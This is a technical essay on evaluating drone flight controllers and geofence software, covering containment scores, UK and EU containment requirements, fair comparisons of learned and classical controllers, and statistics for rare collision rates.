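Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, built a geofence for cars that predicts where the car is heading and brakes or steers as little as necessary to keep it inside. They tested it only in simulation. Their scores include how often the software intervenes unnecessarily, which breach counts omit.

For each decision, they ask whether the car would have left the fence within a short lookahead time if nothing had intervened. This gives four counts: necessary interventions (TP), needless interventions (FP), missed interventions (FN) and correct inaction (TN). A fifth count, CF, covers the necessary interventions that failed to keep the car inside. The standard F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The containment F1 score multiplies it by the share of necessary interventions that worked:

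CF1 = F1 × (TP − CF) / TP = 2(TP − CF) / (2TP + FP + FN).

For one of the two simulated cars, a Lincoln, 98 scenarios were unsafe without intervention and 160 were safe. The best version of the software scored 0.922, with needless interventions in 5.0% of safe cases. Counts that reproduce both figures are 98 necessary interventions, 4 of them unsuccessful, and 8 needless ones: 2 × 94 / (2 × 98 + 8) = 0.922. (The definition refers to single control cycles, but the Lincoln's published false-positive rates all fit one verdict per scenario.)

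A higher score does not always mean fewer breaches, which is a drawback for safety work. If the software had not intervened in those four dangerous scenarios, instead of intervening unsuccessfully, the car would still have left the fence four times, but the score would have risen to 0.940. With no breaches but 17 needless interventions, the score would have been 0.920, slightly lower than the original. A containment F1 score therefore needs the raw counts beside it.

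A different weakness of the median containment distance is that it can hide breaches. For each run, Yu and Scheidegger take the car's smallest signed distance to the fence, positive inside and negative outside, and report the median over all runs. They prefer small positive values because a car that stops just inside has lost little freedom of movement. But nearly half the runs could breach the fence while the median stayed positive. Among the versions chosen for the main comparison on the Lincoln, the one with the smallest median, 0.29 m, had a containment F1 of only 0.737. A drone evaluation should also report the worst distance and the number of negative distances.

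The scores would need several changes for drones:

- The distance has to include the floor and ceiling of the fence as well as its sides, whereas the cars had flat polygons.
- Scoring should use the true position while the controller receives a noisy estimate. Yu and Scheidegger leave localisation noise to future work.
- The lookahead has to cover the time needed to stop. A drone braking from 10 m/s at a 45-degree tilt needs about a second, and more in a tailwind.
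- The fallback has to suit an aircraft. A car can brake to a halt inside the fence, but a drone that cuts its motors keeps moving sideways as it falls.

Evaluators also need to know what would have happened without the intervention. They can replay the same scenario in a simulator with the software off, but they can only repeat a real flight under similar conditions.

### The controller or the fence software?

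When a learned controller flies a drone out of the operational volume, the software that should have stopped it has usually failed too. These are separate faults that engineers fix in different places. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) lists several causes unrelated to the controller's route-planning skill: inaccurate fence data, satellite positioning failures, bad weather and broken actuators.

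Delay in the fence software also matters. One low-cost drone took an average of about 0.27 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 0.006 seconds in simulation. At 10 m/s, a drone travels 2.7 m during the first delay and 6 cm during the second.

Running the fence software separately from the controller helps, but the two may still share a weakness. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) designed a safety monitor for ArduPilot that can run on its own computer. Every 100 milliseconds it checks whether it should respond to a breach of the altitude limit, the maximum range or a polygon boundary, among other emergencies. The flight software reports these breaches to the monitor, so a wrong position estimate in that software could cause errors in both the monitor and the controller.

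Flying each scenario with the fence software on and off helps distinguish controller faults from fence faults. The table counts a breach when the drone leaves the operational volume, because many fences act only after the drone has crossed an inner boundary.

| Software off | Software on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | No breach | The controller failed and the fence software contained it |
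| Breach | Breach | Both failed |
| No breach | Breach | The intervention made things worse, or the flights differed by chance |
| No breach | No breach | The scenario didn't test containment; any intervention was probably needless |

The result of a single pair of flights may be due to chance, but over many pairs, the flights with the geofence software off show which controller stays inside the boundary more reliably. With the software on, a good fence may prevent all breaches by both controllers, even if one is much less reliable. The number of necessary interventions is then more informative than the number of breaches.

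A real drone should still be protected when its fence response is turned off for a test. The evaluator can draw a test fence well inside the operational volume, record crossings without acting on them, and leave an independent failsafe active further out. PX4 can limit its response at a fence to a warning. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* page describes a setting that stops the system from terminating test flights, but changing only that setting leaves the fence on, because the ordinary failsafes stay active and a plane still flies back when it crosses its geofence.

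The log should also record when the policy stopped controlling the drone. Once a failsafe takes over, any further time outside the fence reflects the failsafe's performance. If a pilot overrides the failsafe, ArduPilot adds a backup fence 20 m beyond the one already breached and acts again if the drone reaches it, so a single exit can produce two triggers.

### What regulators require

In the UK, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) sets containment limits at three levels of robustness, which combine how well a safeguard works with how good the evidence for it is. The level depends on the drone's size and the people living or gathering nearby, among other things. Under JARUS's method, a drone lighter than 250 g, such as the 47 g ones flown by Chiu and colleagues, needs only the low level. The CAA's *Containment requirements* state the following:

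| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving the operational volume | below 10⁻³ per flight hour | below 10⁻³ per flight hour | below 10⁻⁴ per flight hour |
| Qualitative alternative | no probable single failure leads outside | no probable single failure leads outside | no remote single failure leads outside |
| Leaving the ground risk buffer | no separate requirement | no single failure leads outside | no single failure leads outside |

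The CAA calls a failure "probable" if it expects the failure to occur at least once in the life of a drone. A "remote" failure is unlikely in the life of one drone but likely to occur several times across all drones of that type.

At every level, the operator must end the flight immediately when the drone leaves the operational volume, so each flight can add at most one exit to the rate. If the fence in the invented log were the edge of the operational volume, the flight would count as one exit, followed by a failure to end the flight.

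Operators may use simulation as evidence, but they must justify that the simulated environment is valid. At medium and high robustness, they must show that their procedure for ending the flight works, either in dedicated flight tests or in a simulation proven valid for that purpose. To justify a simulation, they would have to address differences like the gap between 0.006 and 0.27 seconds in the study by Vagal and colleagues.

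JARUS's main document on SORA 2.5 leaves the detailed requirements to its Annex E. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adopted SORA 2.5 for the European Union, and EASA gives the same limits of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, with similar qualitative alternatives. The Dutch operators' association also cites 1 in 1,000 flight hours as the JARUS figure, but DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025) puts the observed rate at around 1 in 100,000.

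These limits apply to the whole operation, including the fence software and the pilot. Traficom assumes that an operation at the second-lowest of SORA's six assurance levels loses control less than once in 100 flight hours. If it lost control exactly once in 100 hours, at least nine in ten of those losses of control would have to end inside the operational volume to meet the 10⁻³ limit.

The choice between the two routes to approval matters for a learned controller. EASA defines a failure as an event that stops a component from working as intended, and adds that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. If every component works but the network steers the wrong way, the qualitative test may not cover the resulting exit, although it would count towards the hourly rate. However, showing that this rate is below 10⁻³ takes about 3,000 flight hours without an exit.

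At medium and high robustness, the CAA also requires an acceptable development standard for any software whose errors could directly take the drone outside the ground risk buffer. A network with millions of trained weights probably could not meet a standard written for conventional code. The CAA accepts an independent system that ends the flight when the drone leaves the operational volume, so developers have a good reason to keep the final safeguard out of the network.

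## What makes a comparison between two controllers fair?

Even careful counts of collisions and breaches can mislead if one controller had better tuning, more information or easier flights than the other. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli and colleagues found three such inequalities in earlier comparisons of learned and classical quadrotor controllers, all favouring the learned controllers. Much of the learned controllers' lead disappeared when the inequalities were removed in simulation.

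### Three advantages for the learned controller

Both controllers had to follow a point moving along a looping path. The classical baseline was a geometric controller, which calculates thrust and rotation from the errors in position and attitude. Each controller received a score of up to 15 for staying close to the path. This score measures tracking accuracy, not collisions, but the same inequalities between the controllers can distort a collision rate.

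The survey by Kunapuli and colleagues included four papers on learned controllers that also reported a geometric baseline. In all four, the researchers trained the network on an explicit objective but did not tune the baseline on it. Engineers often set the gains of such baselines by hand while the drone hovers, partly because a badly tuned drone may crash in faster flight. In one paper, the researchers also trained the network on moving paths and gave it information about the path ahead. They did not tune the baseline on such paths, and it made only partial use of the path ahead.

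To remove these differences, Kunapuli and colleagues tuned the baseline's gains with an automatic search, using the same score and the same kind of paths as in the network's training. They also gave both controllers the next ten points of the path. The geometric controller uses these points for feedforward, calculating the acceleration the path is about to require before an error appears.

Knowing the path ahead made the biggest difference. The table shows average scores over 1,000 simulated flights of a quadrotor with a fixed arm.

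| Who knows the path ahead | Learned | Geometric | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the learned controller | 13.62 | 11.94 | learned, by 1.68 |
| Only the geometric controller | 11.56 | 13.79 | geometric, by 2.23 |
| Both | 13.62 | 13.79 | geometric, by 0.17 |
| Neither | 11.56 | 11.94 | geometric, by 0.38 |

Tuning was also enough to reverse the ranking of the two controllers. The geometric controller scored 13.49 with hand-tuned gains, slightly below the network's 13.62, and 13.79 with gains from the automatic search. Tuning the gains in hover instead of on moving paths lowered the score by only 0.10.

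Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that geometric control does better on this score, but their results support that only for the drone with an arm. On a plain quadrotor, the learned controller scored 14.20 and the geometric one 13.45. The learned controller recovers faster from a bad start, while the geometric one settles more precisely on the path. In a simulated ball-catching test with about 1.1 seconds to reach the ball, the best network caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37%. With 2 seconds, the network caught 99% and the geometric controller 97%. An evaluator could therefore accurately report either a large lead or a near tie, depending on how much time the test allows.

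### Different simulators, different speeds

Azad and colleagues tested three navigation policies on 18 obstacle scenarios. Their own policy, ClearNav, succeeded in 97.1% of flights, a baseline trained with an older reward in 90.3%, and a reference policy from another simulator, DiffAero, in 61.8%. The reference policy flew in its own simulator, so Azad and colleagues warn that its score reflects the whole software stack. The two simulators differed in image rendering, depth resolution, flight dynamics, time limits and the rules for ending a flight. In the slowest scenario, the reference policy succeeded in 1.4% of flights and collided in 2.7%. The other 96% ended another way, probably by running out of time.

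ClearNav and the baseline flew in the same simulator with the same random seeds, so starts, goals and obstacles matched in all 2,304 pairs of flights. ClearNav collided in 2.9% of its flights and the baseline in 8.2%. But the first stage of training used commanded speeds of 0.5 to 10 m/s for ClearNav and 1 to 5 m/s for the baseline. ClearNav also flew about 50% faster in the tests.

To separate the effects, Azad and colleagues repeated four of the scenarios with the same commanded speeds, 2 to 4 m/s, for both controllers. They replaced ClearNav with a policy that had only one of its three new reward terms, a penalty for flying fast near obstacles. This policy collided in 2.6% of flights and the baseline in 8.4%. The policy still flew faster (2.73 m/s against 2.04 m/s), so slower flight can't explain its lower collision rate. The test supports that one penalty but didn't cover the other two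 terms.

### What must be equal, or at least reported

- **Tuning effort.** Both controllers need tuning on the same objective and the same kinds of scenario. Equal effort is harder to define. The network trained by Kunapuli and colleagues practised for 200 million simulated steps, or about 46 days of flying, while the search for the baseline adjusted only eight numbers. A report should state how many designs and settings the team tried for each controller, including the ones it discarded.
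- **Information.** In the ball-catching test, the best network observed the tip of the drone's arm, whereas the geometric controller observes only the centre of mass. Another network, also limited to the centre of mass, caught 75% of the 1.1-second throws. The extra information thus explains part of the lead over the geometric controller's 37%, but not all of it.
- **Commanded speed.** Both controllers should receive the same command, and the report should also give the speeds they actually flew.
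- **Vehicle.** Mass, motors and delays should match, and so should each side's chance to prepare for them. When Kunapuli and colleagues simulated motors with delays and limits, a network trained with idealised motors scored only 2.9 out of 15, while one trained with the realistic motors scored 13.1. The geometric controller scored 12.7 and 12.6 with the two kinds of preparation.
- **Scenarios.** The team should choose or draw them before seeing any results. On scenes like those used in training, the baseline and the policy with the speed penalty both succeeded in about 99% of flights, so easy tests would have hidden the difference between them. Small details can matter too. With obstacles circling the goal, the baseline succeeded in 11 of 24 flights and ClearNav in 10. When Azad and colleagues dropped a rule that kept the obstacles apart, the baseline again had 11 successes and ClearNav had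 15. With so few flights, chance could also explain the change.
- **Stopping rules.** These include the time limit, the distance from the goal that counts as arrival, and what happens after contact. In ClearNav's slowest scenario, the drone starts 12.5 m from the goal and has 30 seconds. At the lowest commanded speed, 0.5 m/s, a straight flight takes 25 seconds, which leaves little time for detours. A limit of 20 seconds would turn such flights into timeouts, whatever the policy.

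### Blind scoring and flight order

Scorers can bias a comparison even when the conditions are equal. A scorer who expects the new controller to be safer may count a brush against a net as harmless when the new controller is flying and as a collision when the old one is. The three researchers disagreed about what happened in a robot arm's ice-pouring trial even though they had no motive to favor one result.

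The remedy is blind scoring, in which a colleague replaces the controllers' names on logs and videos with random codes. The scorer then applies the written collision rule before learning which controller each code stands for. Khatiri and colleagues used a related safeguard when they labelled simulated flights as safe or unsafe. Three people judged each flight independently, following written guidelines, and the majority decided. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it can't correct a preference that all three share.

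Blinding the people who score the flights doesn't always work, because they may recognise a cautious controller from its flight path. Having a computer apply a fixed distance rule to motion-capture data avoids this problem. Bias is harder to remove from the safety pilot, who may distrust the network and take over early, preventing collisions that would have counted against it. Ideally, the pilot doesn't know which controller is flying, and the report lists takeovers as a separate outcome.

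Flight order matters for a similar reason. If a team flies the baseline all morning and the new controller all afternoon, stronger wind, different light or nicked propellers in the afternoon can affect the comparison. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' robot-arm policy stopped succeeding after someone rearranged the lab. A different policy tested only after the rearrangement might have looked ineffective for the same reason.

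Interleaving the flights protects the comparison against conditions that change over time. Both controllers fly each course, one soon after the other, and a coin toss decides which goes first. Strict alternation is weaker because, if a battery lasts two flights and the baseline always flies first, the new controller always gets the lower voltage. Lee and colleagues found that lower voltage affects thrust. Using a fresh battery for every flight is better still.

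### Which trials are independent?

Two trials are independent if the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. Repeated trials on the same obstacle layout usually aren't independent, because a layout that caused one crash is likely to cause another. A battery's weaknesses affect every flight that uses it, and networks saved at different points in the same training run behave in mostly the same way.

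Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect. If every layout has m repeats, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two repeats of the same layout, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information about the collision rate. With 20 layouts, 10 repeats each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 200 runs carry the information of about 36. The same 200 runs are worth more when they cover more layouts:

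| Layouts | Repeats of each | Equivalent independent runs (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 40 | 5 | 67 |
| 20 | 10 | 36 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 |

For yes-or-no outcomes, r is the variance of the collision rate across layouts divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. When r is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new layout, and when r is 1, repeats add nothing because all runs on a layout end the same way. For example, if the drone collides in half of its runs on one layout in five and never collides on the others, the overall rate is 10%, the variance across layouts is 0.04, and r is 0.04/0.09, or about 0.44.

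The correction can be large even when r is small. Tan and colleagues' 10,240 simulated scenarios shared only 64 obstacle layouts. If r was 0.1, they carried the information of about 600 independent scenarios. Azad and colleagues flew each policy 2,304 times in 288 scenes, eight times in each. With r = 0.1, this is worth about 1,360 independent flights, and with r = 0.5, 512. They based their significance test on the 18 scenarios and not on the individual flights, so related flights within a scenario did not count as separate evidence. (A later section explains tests for such data.)

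The design effect correction applies when the claim is about a larger set of places that the test layouts represent. But an inspection company whose drone flies the same five routes every day cares about those routes, so 40 repeats of each are valuable.

### One network or a training method?

A trained network is a random sample from the networks its training method can produce. The training seed fixes the random numbers used in one training run, so the same method produces a different network when the seed changes. Kaufmann and colleagues trained ten networks of each type in this way.

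An operator who wants to install a particular network needs evidence only about that network, so one training run is enough. But the claim that a new reward function makes drones safer is about all the networks that training with it would produce, and more flights with one network can't establish that.

Suppose a method produces networks whose true collision rates average p and vary with a standard deviation of s. If researchers train k networks and fly each one in n new scenarios, the standard error of the estimated average rate is roughly

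√(s²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)).

With p = 6% and s = 3 percentage points, flying one network 10,000 times gives a standard error of 3.0 points, nearly all of it from the choice of network. Flying five networks 200 times each reduces the standard error to 1.5 points with a tenth of the flights.

Azad and colleagues credit ClearNav's reward terms with the fall in collisions, but they report no repeated training runs. Their 2,304 pairs show convincingly that one network collided less than another in those simulated scenes. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the reward and how much from a lucky training run. The study by Kunapuli and colleagues has the same problem. Its geometric controller beat the learned one by 0.17 points, and the sampling error over 1,000 flights is only about 0.05, but training the learned controller again could shift the result by an unknown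 amount.

Selection makes this worse. If a team trains ten networks, picks the safest and compares it with a baseline trained once, the new method has had nine more chances to produce a safe network. In the example above, the safest of ten networks would typically have a true collision rate of about 1.5% instead of 6%, even if the two methods were equally good. An operator can reasonably pick the best network, provided the final test uses scenarios that played no part in the choice. A comparison of methods should include all ten networks from each method. An automatic search for a classical controller's gains is also random, so it needs several runs.

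### When the same test passes and fails

Borderline scenarios vary from run to run even in a simulator, which could in theory give both controllers exactly the same trial. The best-documented drone example of this variation is PX4-Avoidance, a camera-based obstacle-avoidance module with a conventional planner, built for the PX4 autopilot.

Khatiri and colleagues simulated each of their obstacle layouts nine times. In some layouts, the drone passed the same obstacle on different sides in different runs. They attribute such differences to randomness in the sensors, the flight software, the path planner and the simulator.

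Their data can't be used to estimate how common such layouts are, because their search program was designed to find them. It scored layouts higher if they brought the drone close to obstacles, and added to the score when the nine flight paths differed widely. The set chosen for closer study contained 107 layouts and 956 flight logs. With r = 0.5, these logs would provide about as much information as 190 independent flights, and a confidence interval calculated as if every log were independent would be less than half as wide as it should be.

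In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) give a rough measure of how often a dangerous result disappears when tests of the same module are repeated. They collected 228 tests in which the drone had come within 1.5 m of an obstacle in one simulation, then simulated a random 60 of these three more times. In 7 of the 60 (about 12%), the minimum distance averaged over the three repeats was at least 1.5 m, so the test no longer looked dangerous.

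Researchers can measure the noise between runs by flying the baseline controller through every scenario twice and counting how often the outcomes differ. If one set of runs scores three percentage points better than the other, a three-point lead for a new controller in the same scenarios is weak evidence that it is better.

### Searching for failures doesn't measure a rate

Researchers estimate a collision rate by drawing scenarios at random from the conditions in which the drone will fly. When they want to find weaknesses, they instead search for scenarios in which it fails. Both methods produce a failure percentage, but only random sampling estimates how often the drone fails in use.

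Entrants in the UAV Testing Competition, held every year from 2024 to 2026, write programs that search for obstacle layouts that make PX4-Avoidance crash or fly too close to an obstacle. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition. Each program could add up to four boxes and try 200 layouts per mission in simulation. A layout earned five points if the drone came within 25 cm of a box, two points if within 1 m and one point if within 1.5 m. Because results varied between runs, the organisers simulated each scored layout five times and averaged the points.

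*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the program that won the 2025 competitions. The program deliberately places a wall across the drone's route, with a third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other. The planner tends to route the drone around the short side because that keeps it pointed more directly at the goal. A second wall, close to the first and at right angles to it, then forces the drone into a tight S-bend. A simplified simulator, about ten times as fast as the full one, filters the layouts before the real test.

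The percentage of failures depends heavily on how the tests are chosen. Shrinah and colleagues first generated 2,716 layouts with a program that covered different sizes, angles and passage widths evenly, and 265 of them (10%) brought the drone within 1.5 m of an obstacle. They then trained a neural network on these results to predict the minimum distance and used it to select layouts likely to produce close passes. Of the 900 layouts selected this way, 375 (42%) brought the drone within 1.5 m. This increase came from the choice of layouts rather than a change in the avoidance module. Even the 10% is not a failure rate for ordinary flying, because the program gave equal coverage to types of layout that may be rare in reality. Shrinah and colleagues expect that purely random layouts would have produced far fewer close passes.

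Failures found by search are especially misleading when the search covered only one of the two controllers. Suppose a team collects 100 layouts in which the baseline crashes, then flies the new controller through them. The new controller will probably do better, because nobody searched for layouts that make it crash. Chance also favors the new controller. Suppose the baseline has a 30% chance of crashing in each of 100 layouts, and the team flies it once through each and keeps the 30 or so layouts where it crashed. A new controller with the same crash rates would crash in only about nine of these, so it would appear to have fixed 70% of the failures. The baseline would also crash in only about nine if the team flew it through them again.

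A fair search for failures uses the same program and budget for both controllers. Each controller is then flown through the layouts found for the other, which shows whether they fail in different ways but not how often either would fail in use.

### Turning searched failures into a rate

Random sampling takes many simulations when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, an estimate from N random simulations has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(Np)) (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025, *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*). Measuring a collision rate of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 100,000 simulated flights.

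Rare-event simulation combines searching with sampling. In its most common form, importance sampling, researchers simulate dangerous scenarios more often than they occur naturally and then correct for this with weights. If a scenario has probability p(x) in ordinary operation and q(x) in the simulation programme, its weight is w = p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed flights divided by the total number of simulated flights.

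In an invented example, strong gusts occur in 1% of a drone's flights, but engineers simulate 500 gusty flights and 500 calm ones. Each gusty flight has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each calm one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 100 gusty flights and no calm ones end in a collision, the raw collision rate is 10%, but the estimated rate in operation is 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2%.

A single collision in calm air would add 1.98/1,000 to this estimate and nearly double it. Even 500 calm flights without a collision are compatible with a calm-air rate of up to about 0.6%, three times the estimate. The weights save effort only if the engineers already know where the failures are. Kruse and colleagues warn that a search can miss the less likely kinds of failure and so bias the rate. They search a mathematically transformed version of the scenarios, in which separate kinds of failure are easier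 to reach. They tested the idea on a simulated racing car and on an F-16 that has to pull out of a dive.

Weighted results also need different confidence limits. As Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, explain, ordinary binomial intervals don't apply, because each failure now counts by its weight instead of as one. Their method draws a share α of the scenarios from the suspected danger zone and the rest from ordinary conditions, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If Z is the estimated rate and V the variance of the weighted results, then with confidence 1 − β the true rate is at most

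Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

For the gust example, the 95% limit is about 2%, ten times the estimate. Two collisions in 1,000 randomly drawn flights would give a tighter upper limit of about 0.6%. The method's advantage appears at larger N, because the last term of the formula shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In a car-braking simulation, the limit of Dietrich and colleagues approached the true rate faster than the ordinary limit did. They also applied the method to a simulated quadrotor.

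On long flights, small differences between searches can change the weights so much that a few flights dominate the result. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) calculates a flight's weight by multiplying the weights of the disturbances at every time step. If a search makes the chosen gust 10% more likely than normal at each of 100 steps, the flight's weight falls to about 0.00007. The paper addresses this problem with a neural network that learns which disturbances to favour in each state of the vehicle.

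In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues moved from ordinary scenarios to failures through intermediate stages instead of in one jump, and estimated the ratio between each stage and the next. Three stages with a ratio of 1 in 10 each, for example, give a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. They used the method to compare two learned navigation systems, among other things. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied failure-search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where ordinary random testing had found none.

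All these methods need p(x), the probability of each scenario in ordinary operation. Engineers can estimate it for wind from weather records, but estimating it for obstacle layouts is much harder, and nobody knows how often a delivery drone meets two walls arranged like those of Shrinah and Eder. Without p(x), engineers can't convert the competition's results into a failure rate. A fair comparison must use the same p(x) for both controllers and a separate search for each, because they fail in different scenarios.

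## What can a few dozen flights show about one controller?

If a team has written down its collision rule, drawn its courses fairly and flown 20 of them without a collision, the result rules out collision rates above about 14% at 95% confidence. The drone might still crash in one flight out of eight, or almost never, and finding out which takes many more flights. For events as rare as an exit from the operational volume, testing takes thousands of flight hours.

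### An interval for one rate

If a drone collides in k of n independent flights, the observed collision rate is p̂ = k/n. The textbook 95% interval around it is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

This formula assumes that observed rates scatter around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve. When collisions are rare they don't, because a count can't fall below zero. After 20 flights without a collision, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies a collision rate of exactly zero. If the true rate is 5%, intervals calculated this way from 20 flights contain it only 64% of the time, mostly because more than a third of such tests have no collisions. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reject the formula for safety work for this reason. Their paper, *CORE-RL*, describes a procedure for testing learned policies that the buyer can't look inside.

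The Wilson interval keeps every rate p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that belongs to p instead of the one that belongs to p̂. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, lists these limits for every possible result of ten trials. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

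The Clopper-Pearson, or exact, interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the collision rate at which k or fewer collisions in n flights would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have that probability. The upper limit equals the 97.5% quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the rate and the number of flights. The Wilson interval can contain it less often. If the true rate is 0.8%, a single collision in 20 flights raises the Wilson interval's lower limit to 0.9%, so it contains the true rate in only 85% of such tests, compared with 99% for Clopper-Pearson. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses the exact Clopper-Pearson interval for its guarantee, even though it is wider, and *Probabilistic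 Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a safe default. The Wilson interval is fine for describing a result, but a safety claim should use Clopper-Pearson.

| 95% interval after 20 flights | No collisions | One collision |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
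| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

The method in the last row starts from a prior, a probability distribution for what the evaluator believed before the flights. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, for its robot trials. For collisions, the same prior gives the posterior distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the resulting interval. A confidence interval doesn't support that statement, although people often read it that way.

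With so few flights, the choice of prior can matter more than the data. A team that trusts its drone might choose a prior equivalent to 99 earlier flights without a collision. That prior alone sets the one-sided 95% upper limit on the collision rate at 3.0%, and 20 clean flights lower it only to 2.5%. With a uniform prior, the same 20 flights would give a limit of 13.3%.

### Zero collisions and the rule of three

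A buyer or regulator usually needs only an upper limit, so the evaluator can put the whole 5% on that side. After n flights without a collision, the limit is the rate p at which such a clean run would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a controller completes n flights without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. For 20 flights this gives 15%, while the exact limit is 13.9%. For 300 flights both are about 1%. The approximation always slightly overestimates the limit, so it is cautious.

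The table shows the exact one-sided 95% limits.

| Flights | No collisions | One collision | Two collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |

Lee and colleagues' 20 outdoor flights belong in the second row. If one had ended in a collision, the limit would have risen from 14% to 22%, so how strictly a collision is defined can affect the limit as much as several extra flights.

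GS and colleagues turn such limits into an acceptance test. The buyer sets the highest tolerable failure rate in advance and accepts the policy only if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is no higher. A trial fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a drone can't pass by hovering at the start. To show a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a team needs 59 flights if none fail, 93 if one fails or 124 if two fail.

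The team has to choose one of these numbers before the test starts. If it plans 59 flights but adds 34 more when exactly one fails, it will accept a drone with a true failure rate of 5% about 7.5% of the time, instead of at most 5%.

The flights also have to be independent. If 300 clean flights cover only 30 obstacle layouts, and repeats on one layout have a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as about 55 independent flights, and the limit is 5% rather than 1%. That correlation can't be estimated from a clean record, because all the outcomes are the same. The safest remedy is a new layout for every flight.

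### From flights to flight hours

For rates per hour, the Poisson model replaces the binomial. If events occur at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of x events in T hours is

e^(−λT)(λT)^x / x!

With no events, this probability is e^(−λT). Setting it to 0.05 gives an upper limit of λ = 3.0/T, which is the rule of three again. The upper limit is 4.7/T with one event and 6.3/T with two.

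Short flights provide very little information about hourly rates. Lee and colleagues' 20 flights lasted 295 seconds in total, and their results are compatible with up to 37 collisions per flight hour. At low and medium robustness, the regulators' limit is that a drone leaves its operational volume less than once in 1,000 hours. Showing that a drone meets this limit takes about 3,000 flight hours without an exit, or 4,700 with one. The limit for high robustness is once in 10,000 hours, which takes 30,000 hours without an exit to show.

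Regulators already use this arithmetic. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) cites the rule of three and sets a nominal 3,000 flight hours without loss of control for drones at SAIL III, the third of SORA's six assurance levels. Loss of control may or may not take the drone outside its permitted area. The CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* sets 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 hours without a failure for the four lowest levels.

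Poland's aviation authority, commenting on the draft of EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance*, calculated that 3,000 flight hours would take 375 days at eight hours a day. At that pace, a single drone would need about ten years to fly 30,000 hours. Testers may share the hours among several drones, and EASA may accept some laboratory tests or earlier operations instead.

The drone maker Wingtra asked what would happen if a failure came after 2,000 successful hours. EASA's final text requires the applicant to find the cause. If the fix is a design change that could invalidate the earlier hours, the applicant must run extra tests to show that those hours still count, and in extreme cases must restart the campaign. One failure in 3,000 hours raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 1.6 per 1,000 hours. Keeping the old hours and disregarding the failure is reasonable only if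 engineers have good evidence that they removed its cause and didn't introduce a new one.

### What the hours assume

The simple calculation assumes that risk is constant. The result still holds if risk changes from minute to minute, provided the test contains the same mix of conditions as later service. Worn motors and ageing batteries can change that mix, so a test with new drones provides little evidence about their safety in their second year.

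Flying in unrepresentative conditions can distort the results more. Suppose a drone spends 2% of its working hours in strong gusts, and leaves the operational volume once every ten gusty hours but never in calm air. Its overall rate is two exits per 1,000 hours, twice the limit. A team that never tests in strong gusts could fly 3,000 hours, or 30,000, without seeing an exit.

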